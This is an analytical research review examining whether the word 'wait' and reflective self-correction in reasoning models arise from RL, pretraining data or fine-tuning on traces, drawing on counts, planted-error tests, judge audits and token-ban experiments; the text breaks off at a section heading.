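DeepSeek's developers presented R1-Zero's reflection as something the model had developed by itself. They skipped SFT, leaving the model no examples of reasoning to copy, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could find. Instead, they used RL to reward correct answers and a fixed layout. During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this process self-evolution and treats the sudden rise of "wait" as a sign of it.

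The rise shows that RL made reflection more frequent. To show that RL created it, we also need to know how often the base model reflected. Within three months, three research groups had looked for reflection in base models.

### Reflection before RL

Liu and colleagues also used their 500 mathematics problems to look for reflection. They gave the R1 template to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and some of its solutions already sounded like R1-Zero's. One breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another starts a new idea with "Aha!"

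To measure how common this was, they searched for 15 expressions such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it produced too many false matches. The stricter list still produced false matches, such as an instruction to increase a number "and check again", which is an ordinary step in a search. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses too, and combined the two methods so that each could filter out the other's errors.

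By this measure, nearly all the base models tested, including DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 models, reflected on some problems, and R1-Zero reflected on more. But the measure counts a problem if at least one of eight responses contains reflection, which inflates the scores of models that seldom reflect. A model that reflects in 5% of its responses would score about 34%.

Liu and colleagues also measured response length, which DeepSeek's word counts don't account for. Correct solutions averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. That is more than the five- to sevenfold rise in DeepSeek's count of ten reflection words, although the two figures come from different sets of problems.

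*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested a related ability, which was whether a model could still reach the correct answer after being given worked reasoning with deliberate errors in it. In checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining, this ability appeared early and improved steadily. After 4 trillion tokens, the 7B model could correct itself on six tasks. The test measures whether a model recovers from someone else's error, so it gives little evidence of how often the model would reconsider its own work.

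In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues asked why RL helps some models more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical RL on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and Qwen improved far more. They looked for four behaviours: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed these before RL, while Llama at first lacked them.

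They then primed Llama with examples containing these behaviours, and after the same RL it matched or outperformed Qwen. Llama also matched Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to contain more of the behaviours. Because Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's training and got a different outcome, their result is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models. It indicates that RL depends on behaviours the model already has, and that a model can learn them from ordinary training text.

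### The behaviour and the word

These replies concern reflective behaviour, in which a model checks, doubts or revises an earlier step. They don't establish where "wait" came from, because a model can reconsider a step without writing that word. It can write "recheck" instead, or just redo the calculation.

A model can correct errors while hardly ever writing "wait". Essential AI found that OLMo 2 7B could correct planted errors, but Kou and colleagues found that its base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens and that its SFT, DPO and Instruct checkpoints never wrote it. The Qwen2.5 base models similarly used "double-check", "recheck" and "re-evaluate" in Liu and colleagues' samples, but Kou and colleagues found that they almost never wrote "wait".

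Each model family has its own expressions for reflection. Llama models often wrote "think again", for instance, and the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-examine". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this. If they are right, a model's choice of reflection word may depend on its pretraining data even where RL determines how often it reflects.

DeepSeek's account could be wrong about where reflection came from, since base models already reflect, and still be right that RL made "wait" the usual way of expressing it. Kou and colleagues tested the claim about "wait".

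### Eighteen zero-RL runs

If RL tends to introduce "wait", the word should appear after RL on base models that don't use it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 such runs, 14 from released models and four they trained themselves. In 17 of them, the final model wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The table shows seven of the runs.

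| Base model | RL run | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Kou and colleagues | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8.6% → 30.8% | under 0.01 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Kou and colleagues | 41.2% → 84.1% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
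| Qwen3-14B | General-Reasoner | 79.2% → 85.2% | 0 → 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-Reasoner | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is the clearest case. Kou and colleagues sampled 800 responses from it and found "wait" 4 times in 2,379,766 tokens. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, never wrote the word in 424,454 tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on R1's reasoning traces, and the resulting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the Open-Reasoner-Zero sample would have contained "wait" about 7,700 times. The two models solve nearly the same share of problems, 91.4% and 89.5%.

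The accuracy gain of 80.6 points overstates what RL taught Open-Reasoner-Zero, because the base model does badly with that run's prompt template. With the prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another zero-RL project, the same base model solves 50.4% of the problems, which leaves a gain of 41 points. The base model hardly ever wrote "wait" with any of the prompts, so the word's rarity doesn't depend on the template.

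Kou and colleagues changed one of their selection rules partway through the study. Some released models scored far below their developers' published results, which suggested that the test was not running them properly. The researchers then counted a released run only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. Such a change can bias a count, but it made little difference here. Without the new rule, the result is 22 of 23 runs.

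The 18 runs start from only nine base models, eight from the Qwen family and one, Mistral-Small-24B, from another developer. Fourteen of the runs start from Qwen2.5 models, including four from the same 1.5B model. If something about Qwen2.5's pretraining made "wait" especially hard to acquire, it would affect most of the runs. Runs from other families would therefore add more evidence than further runs from Qwen2.5.

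The results show that large gains in mathematics don't require "wait". They also make it unlikely that RL with a reward for correct answers usually leads a model to use the word. This may simply be because RL can seldom reward a word the model almost never samples.

### Mid-training as a source

Olmo 3's published checkpoints let us trace when "wait" became common within a single model. Kou and colleagues found the word 0.03 or 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at three pretraining checkpoints. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training and 4.94 after the long-document phase that completes the base model. The word therefore became common before any SFT, preference tuning or RL.

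A panel of annotators judged 2 of 27 occurrences from the end of pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from the end of mid-training. If those small samples are representative, reflective uses rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues had decided beforehand to describe the mid-training uses as reflective only if at least 75% were, and the sample reached 56%. They therefore claim that the word became common at this stage, but not that most of its uses were reflective.

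These checkpoints are hard to compare because the model solved 0.1% of the MATH-500 problems at the end of pretraining and 35.7% after mid-training. The earlier checkpoint may have written few proper solutions, and so had few chances to interrupt one with "wait". Part of the hundredfold increase in the word's use could come from learning to write solutions at all. One could check this by giving the earlier checkpoint the later one's solutions, cut off just before "wait", and recording the probability it assigns to the word.

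But learning to solve problems can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen2.5-32B base model solves half the problems with a suitable prompt and still almost never writes "wait". Olmo 3's mid-training data also includes billions of tokens of reasoning traces, which are an obvious source of the word. The timing fits this explanation, although it doesn't show which documents were responsible.

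Two other base models, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, fit as well. Both also had reasoning data in their pretraining mixtures, and they write "wait" 4.95 and 4.18 times per 1,000 tokens, respectively. Kou and colleagues tested no earlier checkpoints of either model, so these counts don't show when either model picked up the word.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Developers also often fine-tune a model on the reasoning traces of a stronger one. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models whose training included such traces and whose starting model didn't use "wait", and 13 of them picked up the word. The table shows four that had only SFT between the two measurements.

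| Model | Starting model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.8% → 79.9% | 0 → 4.05 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.8% → 79.2% | 0 → 3.19 |

OpenThinker-7B gained only 5 points of accuracy while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 54, yet OpenThinker-7B's use of "wait" increased more. Together with the zero-RL runs, this suggests that the word's frequency has little to do with how much a model improves and depends much more on whether the model trained on text that contains it.

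Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B are harder to interpret because they went through RL after their first round of fine-tuning, and outsiders can't test the checkpoints in between. Qwen's developers also haven't published the examples they used to start QwQ's training. Kou and colleagues group these models with the others based on their documented recipes, so the models' "wait" could in principle have come from the later RL.

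Kou and colleagues provide more direct evidence that example answers can introduce the word. After they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions containing "wait", it used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 0.03 after fine-tuning on the same solutions with the word deleted. The two sets of examples differed only in that word, so its presence caused the difference. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to introduce "wait", although the solutions were artificial.

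### The exceptions

Only one zero-RL run acquired "wait". It started from the Qwen3-4B base model and used General-Reasoner, a recipe for training on reasoning problems from many subjects. The base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens (95% interval 0.24 to 0.34). Most uses open a sentence in which the model corrects itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

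The exact rate is uncertain. With other sampling settings and seeds, Kou and colleagues measured rates between 0.14 and 0.37. All are well above the 0.05 threshold, so the exception is real, although the word is still about a tenth as common as in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Neither the recipe nor the base model alone was enough to produce this result. General-Reasoner training left the rate at zero in two Qwen2.5 models and brought it to 0.04 in Qwen3-14B. Kou and colleagues' GRPO run from Qwen3-4B ended at 0.03. The result seems to have come either from combining this recipe with this base model or from chance in a single training run. Repeating the General-Reasoner run with a new seed would help distinguish these explanations.

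Kou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3-4B base model had a latent preference for "wait". Qwen's developers describe a pretraining stage with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, but it is unclear from their description whether this included reasoning traces. The single occurrence in 434,190 tokens doesn't support the idea, because it is hardly different from finding none in a similar sample from Qwen2.5-32B. The same Qwen3-4B model wrote "wait" 0.02 times per 1,000 tokens with the prompt from Kou and colleagues' own run, which is a better clue.

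The Qwen3 runs ended at rates of 0.29, 0.04 and 0.03, while every run from Qwen2.5 or Mistral ended below 0.01. This pattern would make sense if the Qwen3 base models already used "wait" slightly more often than the others did. If so, General-Reasoner made a rare word more common. Someone who defines discovery by a threshold could still say that it discovered the word, since the rate rose from practically nothing to one that a reader would notice.

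OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is the exception among the models trained on traces. NVIDIA fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-7B on answers from a later version of R1. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. At that rate, roughly one token in ten is a "but", so some of the responses may have been stuck in loops.

Kou and colleagues interpret this case as evidence that a model adopts the particular words in its traces. That is plausible, but checking it requires counting the words in those traces. If they contain mostly "but" and "perhaps", the exception supports the general explanation. If "wait" is common in them, something prevented the model from learning it.

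The two exceptions also depend on the different thresholds Kou and colleagues use for the two groups. They count a model fine-tuned on traces as having acquired the word at 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, ten times the threshold for the RL runs. The contrast is equally strong if either threshold is applied to both groups. At 0.05, Nemotron would count too, giving 14 of 14 fine-tuned models and 1 of 18 RL runs. At 0.5, the figures would be 13 of 14 and 0 of 18.

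### Newer base models already write it

Qwen's recent base models no longer provide a starting point without the word. In the Qwen2.5 base models "wait" is practically absent, and in those of Qwen3 its rate is at most 0.03 per 1,000 tokens. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested use it regularly:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2.21 | 0.90 |
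| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 1.43 |

These rates count only finished responses. Post-training made the word rarer in the two smaller models and more common in the two larger ones. Comparing the base and final checkpoints would therefore show a moderate rise or fall from post-training, but not where the word came from.

Outsiders also can't look further back in training. Qwen's developers may have added reasoning traces to the training mixture, as Olmo 3's did. The web data may also have included traces from R1 and similar models, which have circulated online since early 2025. Either would put the word into the base model, and finding out when it arrived would require a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the relevant data.

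Because of this change, a zero-RL run from Qwen3.5 can show whether RL makes "wait" more or less common, but not whether RL alone would have introduced it. Testing that requires older base models, or new ones trained on text without reasoning traces. Some developers release no base model. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B writes "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens, but outsiders have no base checkpoint to compare it with.

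### What might differ at larger scale

Most of this evidence is observational. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B share a base model, but besides the use of traces, their training differed in the problems, the length of the responses and much else. The experiment with planted solutions avoids this difficulty for SFT. Nobody has done the equivalent for mid-training, which would mean repeating Olmo 3's run without the reasoning traces and counting "wait" afterwards.

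The tests also cover a narrow range of text. All the RL runs used rewards for final answers, and Kou and colleagues counted the word mainly in English mathematics. They also tested one zero-RL model based on Qwen2.5-7B on five other benchmarks, including science questions from MMLU-Pro, and found the word at most three times on each. Whether RL would introduce "wait", or an equivalent word, in other languages or in long programming tasks remains untested.

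Size is a more serious limit, since the largest base model in the comparison has 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3-Base has more than 20 times as many. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes writes "wait", but they didn't report how often. R1-Zero might therefore be more like the General-Reasoner exception, in which RL made a rare word common, than like the 17 other runs.

A still larger run has since revived the claim that RL produces reflection. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. They report that self-verification emerged spontaneously, along with an anthropomorphic tone and solutions in numbered steps. After the first stage of RL, the model solved 84.2% of the 2026 AIME problems.

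As Kou and colleagues point out, the study doesn't report how often the base model wrote "wait". We therefore can't tell from it whether RL introduced the word or made it more frequent. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the reasoning abilities as latent in the base model, and say that reasoning tokens had very low probabilities there. Although they emphasize spontaneous emergence, their description fits amplification better than invention.

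Tang and colleagues' training method might nevertheless make some words more likely that the runs in Kou and colleagues' sample would have left rare. In standard GRPO, a token can stop contributing to an update once its probability has changed by more than a set amount, and a rare token can reach that limit while it is still rare. Tang and colleagues wanted to amplify improbable reasoning tokens, so they used a variant that caps a token's weight in the update but lets every token keep contributing. In tests on their 104-billion-parameter model, the variant raised the reward faster than GRPO but was less stable.

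Training the final Ring-Zero model also involved supervised fine-tuning. After the first RL stage, Tang and colleagues collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model remove redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the edited solutions. Two more stages of RL followed. A word in the final model's output could have appeared in the first stage and persisted through the fine-tuning, or become common only later.

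To find the stage at which "wait" entered Ring-Zero, one would count it in the base model's output and again after each of the four training stages. The base model's count matters most. If a million tokens sampled with the RL prompt contained no "wait", the base model's rate would probably be below 0.003 per 1,000 tokens, or somewhat higher if the word comes in clusters. A later rate of several per 1,000 would then be the strongest evidence yet that RL can make the word common when the base model almost never wrote it. If the base model already wrote it once per 1,000 tokens, the same later rate would show only that RL had made it more frequent.

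## Checking what a rising count of "wait" means

During the OLMo 3 RL-Zero run, the model began to write "wait" more often, but it also began to use the word differently, which a word count doesn't capture. In the pair of solutions from Kou and colleagues in which the count rose from 10 to 36, the base model questions a result with "Wait, is that correct?" and "Wait, that can't be right." The final checkpoint also uses "wait" to restate a value that was already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

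Across the whole sample, sentences that open with "wait" also shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. The share of occurrences that only continue a chain, such as the second "wait" in "Wait, wait", rose from 11.8% to 21.3%. Without those occurrences, the rate still more than doubles, from about 4.3 to 9.8 per 1,000 tokens. Most of the increase therefore comes from separate uses of the word, which may or may not follow a mistake or lead to a correction.

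### A test with planted errors

To find out whether the word signals a mistake, Kou and colleagues planted mistakes themselves:

1. For each problem, they took several steps of correct working and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it. To give an invented example, one version might contain 17 × 6 = 102 and the other 17 × 6 = 112.
2. They had each checkpoint continue both versions.
3. They recorded whether a reflection word appeared within the next two sentences.

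The hit rate $H$ is the share of versions with an error after which the word appears. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of correct versions after which it appears. Two further measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The theory assumes that the model's evidence that something is wrong varies, and that the model writes "wait" when this evidence passes a threshold. The sensitivity $d'$ measures the difference between the average evidence after wrong working and after correct working. It is zero if the word is equally common after both. The criterion $c$ measures the height of the threshold, so a lower value means the model writes the word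 more readily.

The table gives the results for "wait" alone.

| | Base model | Final RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, $H$ | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate, $F$ | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| $z(H)$ | −0.073 | 0.634 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.845 | −0.662 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues report a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.29 after RL, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 1.44. "Wait" distinguished wrong working from correct working better than before RL, and the model also wrote it more readily in both cases. The increased readiness alone doesn't explain the 73.7% hit rate. If $d'$ had stayed at 0.77, a false-alarm rate of 25.4% would have gone with a hit rate of about 54%.

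Kou and colleagues had expected false alarms to rise while sensitivity ($d'$) stayed level, because words often lose meaning as people use them more. The results on their main measure, which counted any of several reflection words, also contradicted this prediction, with $d'$ rising from 0.57 to 1.09 and $c$ falling from 0.11 to −0.24.

A better signal of errors can still be wrong most of the time. If 10% of the passages in a model's ordinary working contain an error, and the rates in the table apply, 21% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 24% of the final checkpoint's. But RL also made the model more accurate. If errors became half as common, only 13% of the final checkpoint's uses would follow one. A reader who took each "wait" as a sign of an error would be wrong more often after RL than before, even though the word had become a better signal.

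The two OLMo Think models, which went through SFT and DPO before RL, changed much less. During RL, $d'$ for any reflection word went from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model. The criterion fell slightly in the 7B model and rose slightly in the 32B model. Researchers therefore have to measure what a "wait" means at each checkpoint.

The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, which a model may handle differently from its own mistakes. Essential AI's test has the same limitation. The rise in $d'$ could also come from better arithmetic, with no change in how the model uses "wait". A hit means only that "wait" appeared. The model may then correct the error, or recheck the step and accept it.

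### When a language model labels the revisions

To count revisions directly, someone has to read the responses and mark the sentences that change or reject an earlier step. Researchers often use another language model for this, because a training run produces far more text than people can read. Kou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their main judge. By its labels, revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences over the RL-Zero run. Combined with the word counts, this would suggest that RL taught the model to write "wait" more and revise less.

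They then tested the judge against a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training, who labelled 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint had produced each one. The panel discussed each sentence until it agreed on a label. Some sentences came from the base model and some from a late checkpoint, which Kou and colleagues describe as the final one in one place and as step 1,900 in another. The sample deliberately included certain kinds of sentence, such as those with "wait", so they reweighted the results to estimate the share of revisions in the full text.

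| Labels from | Base model | Late checkpoint | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

Revisions became more common according to the panel's labels. They rose by nearly the same amount in the labels from the second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but fell by about half in the first judge's labels.

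The two judges have similar scores on Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so comparing those scores would not have revealed the problem. The trend reversed because the first judge made errors at different rates at the two checkpoints. It marked 26.0% of the base model's sentences as revisions. If only 1.3% were revisions, it wrongly marked at least 25% of the rest. At the late checkpoint it marked 12.9% of sentences, so it wrongly marked at most 15% of those that were not revisions. Applying the same error-rate correction to both checkpoints would therefore not fix the trend.

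All of these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Because of the reweighting, a few misjudged sentences of a common type could account for much of the first judge's 26.0%. The annotators also didn't label the sentences independently first, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed. In a separate audit of 59 sentences, the first judge's κ was only 0.19. Kou and colleagues removed the judge's revision counts from their main findings, under a rule they had set before the 60-sentence audit.

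The audit shows that a judge's errors can reverse a measured trend, but not how often this happens. A study that uses a language model to track behaviour during training should therefore have people label some text from every checkpoint it compares. It should report the judge's miss rate and false positive rate for each checkpoint, because an overall agreement score can hide a change in either rate between checkpoints.

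### Whether reflection changes the answer

Even a genuine revision may not improve the result. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after a reasoning model reaches its first answer. The researchers collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark every place where a response stated a possible final answer, and treated the text between two such places as a reflection. People checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted about 94%.

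Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives the accuracy of the first and final answers for six of the models, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net share of errors removed |
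|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

Across all eight models, reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Kang and colleagues rightly conclude that the first answer matters most, but reflection corrects few answers partly because most are already right. Its contribution looks larger as a share of the first answers' errors. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B went from 92.2% to 97.4%, which removed two thirds of its errors.

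Some of that gain may come from how Kang and colleagues extracted answers. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for a first answer, the response seems to contain a wrong answer followed by a correction. An extractor that is wrong about 6% of the time could produce much of a five-point gain on an easy benchmark.

A separate experiment supports a real but modest benefit from reasoning past the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect Qwen3-8B's first answer and used it to end the reasoning there. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

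Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after RL. In MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, RL raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1. In the 32B version, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3. RL made both models' first answers more accurate but hardly changed how much they gained from later reflection.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first statement of the answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal. The models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers. Reflection in the training data can therefore help a model without teaching it to correct itself. Raising the share of solutions in which a wrong answer becomes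 right, from none to all, didn't make either model better at correcting its own answers.

None of this covers reflection before the first answer. If a model writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation, fixes a sign and then reaches the right result, it counts here as having been right the first time. Such corrections could be common, and they are the closest match to what the test with planted errors measures.

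The models also gave an answer more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen3-8B gave an answer 6.9 times per response on MATH-500 and 4.3 times on the 2024 AIME problems. If "wait" often introduces another check of a finished answer, its count may rise just because the problems have become easier for the model.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach anywhere in the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle, and sampled responses every 50 steps. GPT-4o then labelled more than a million responses for a shift, meaning that the model gives up one strategy and adopts another.

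Only about 6.31% of the responses contained a shift. The share didn't grow with training, and responses with a shift were usually less accurate than the rest. Under a stricter definition, a shift counts as an "aha moment" only if all earlier checkpoints usually fail on the problem and seldom shift, and the current checkpoint's responses with a shift are correct more often than its responses overall. Such moments were extremely rare.

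Lower accuracy after a shift doesn't show that shifting does harm, because a model is more likely to change its approach when the problem is hard or its first attempt is going badly, and it would often have failed anyway. RL also improved these models only slightly, so the result may not apply to runs with large gains. The most thoroughly tested model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 31% to 35% on MATH-500.

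GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority of human annotators on MATH-500 (κ = 0.79), but a single agreement figure can't rule out errors that vary between checkpoints. The method also automatically counted responses without certain cue words as having no shift, so it misses cases where a model changes course without using those words.

### Removing and inserting the words

If writing "wait" helps a model reach correct answers, accuracy should fall when the model can't write it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by making a list of words almost impossible to sample. The table gives accuracy without and with the ban.

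| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

Responses became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy changed little. Each AIME set has 30 problems and each model answered each problem five times, so a two-point change in accuracy is three responses out of 150.

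The result is weaker evidence about "wait" than the paper's title suggests, because the ban covered 17 words, including "but", "check", "verify", "again" and "now". The ban also didn't stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still tested its solution in both original equations without announcing it. The experiment therefore shows that these models can do without the banned words, but it doesn't establish whether they need reflection.

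The ban lowered smaller models' scores more. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, which had learned to reason from a larger model's output, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on another model's traces depend on the wording of those traces, while models trained with RL don't. Size explains the results equally well, since the three models that still did well on AIME under the ban were all larger than 14B, except Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is from a different family. A vision model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, also dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% on one set of visual problems.

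Another experiment fits neither explanation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising "wait", "but" and six similar expressions barely reduced the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, although that model is both small and trained on another model's traces. The paper also reports that inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, so a rising count may partly measure this repetition.

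Kou and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that reflection words matter more. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian et al., 2025) found that suppressing these words lowers accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) found that turning points in the text tend to occur where measurements of the model's internal state show its favoured answer changing.

Researchers can also insert the word themselves. Kou and colleagues added "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and used their main judge to detect whether the model then revised that step. The base model did so in 11.7% of cases after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,"; the final RL-Zero checkpoint did so in 20.8% and 5.5%. The larger gap suggests that "Wait," had come to trigger revision, but Kou and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because, in a human check of 40 continuations, the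 judge found only 26.8% of the revisions that people found. "Hold on," also had about the same effect, so the effect may not be specific to the word "wait".

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting a model to reconsider helped, although its spontaneous shifts didn't. They let the model finish its answer, then asked again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." When the model had been uncertain the first time, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points. The gain may come just from having a second attempt, and replacing the cue with a neutral sentence would test that. Either way, a model can gain little from the "wait" it writes unprompted even if it benefits from being told to reconsider.

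### Checks before calling it a change in behaviour

A higher count is evidence that a model writes "wait" more often. Further tests on both the earlier and the later checkpoint are needed to show whether it also checks its work more, notices more errors or corrects more of them.

1. When reading matches to check the detector, also sort them by function. Useful categories are questioning a step, restating something correct, rechecking a finished answer, and continuing a chain or loop.
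2. Plant the same errors in the same working for every checkpoint, and report hits and false alarms as well as $d'$. Add some errors taken from the model's own failed solutions.
3. If a language model labels the behaviour, compare it with human labels at each checkpoint. Small samples won't do for small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in revisions from 10% to 15%, one needs about 700 randomly chosen sentences per checkpoint.
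4. Record the result that the model held before and after each "wait", including intermediate results. Count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, because a model that doubts itself more may produce more of both.
5. Ban "wait" alone, and in a separate run ban an ordinary connective that is about as frequent. If losing "wait" costs the later checkpoint more accuracy than losing the connective, and the earlier checkpoint shows no such gap, the model has probably come to rely on the word. If accuracy holds, read some of the responses to see whether the model still checks its steps in other words.

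## From the stage to the data or reward responsible

Suppose a word appears 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens in text from an SFT checkpoint and 2.0 times in text from the DPO checkpoint trained from it. If the sampling was sound, the DPO run caused the increase. A saved checkpoint stays the same until someone trains it, unlike a patient in a medical trial, who may get better or worse without treatment. Without the run, the rate would still be 0.5.

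This supports only the claim that this training run as a whole, starting from this SFT checkpoint, raised the word's rate on these prompts from 0.5 to 2.0. A developer who wants to remove the word also needs to know which part of the run to change.

### What a stage contains

Any of these parts of a stage could raise the rate of a word:

- The examples may contain the word often, or more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones.
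- The loss determines what the model learns from the examples.
- The prompts determine which kinds of text the model practises.
- If training favours longer answers, the model may write more of the asides or closing paragraphs in which the word is common.
- Synthetic text can pass on the habits of the model that wrote it.
- The random seed sets the order of the examples and, in RL, affects which answers the model happens to sample.
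- The developer also chooses the learning rate, the number of steps and which candidate to publish.

The effect of a stage also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. For example, a developer could train a model in four ways, with or without the word in the SFT examples and with or without RL afterwards. The table gives invented rates of the word per 1,000 tokens.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
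| Word absent from SFT examples | 0 | 0 |
| Word present in SFT examples | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The word needs both SFT and RL to become common, so dividing the increase between the two stages doesn't show what would happen if the developer changed one of them. A comparison of the checkpoints in the bottom row would attribute 95% of the final rate to RL, but removing the word from the SFT examples would prevent all of it.

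In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted habits in a model. The original model lacked some of the habits, so they planted them in the SFT examples as well as in the DPO pairs. They argue that if a model hardly ever shows a trait after SFT, later training almost certainly can't teach it without damaging other abilities.

### What doesn't follow from a jump

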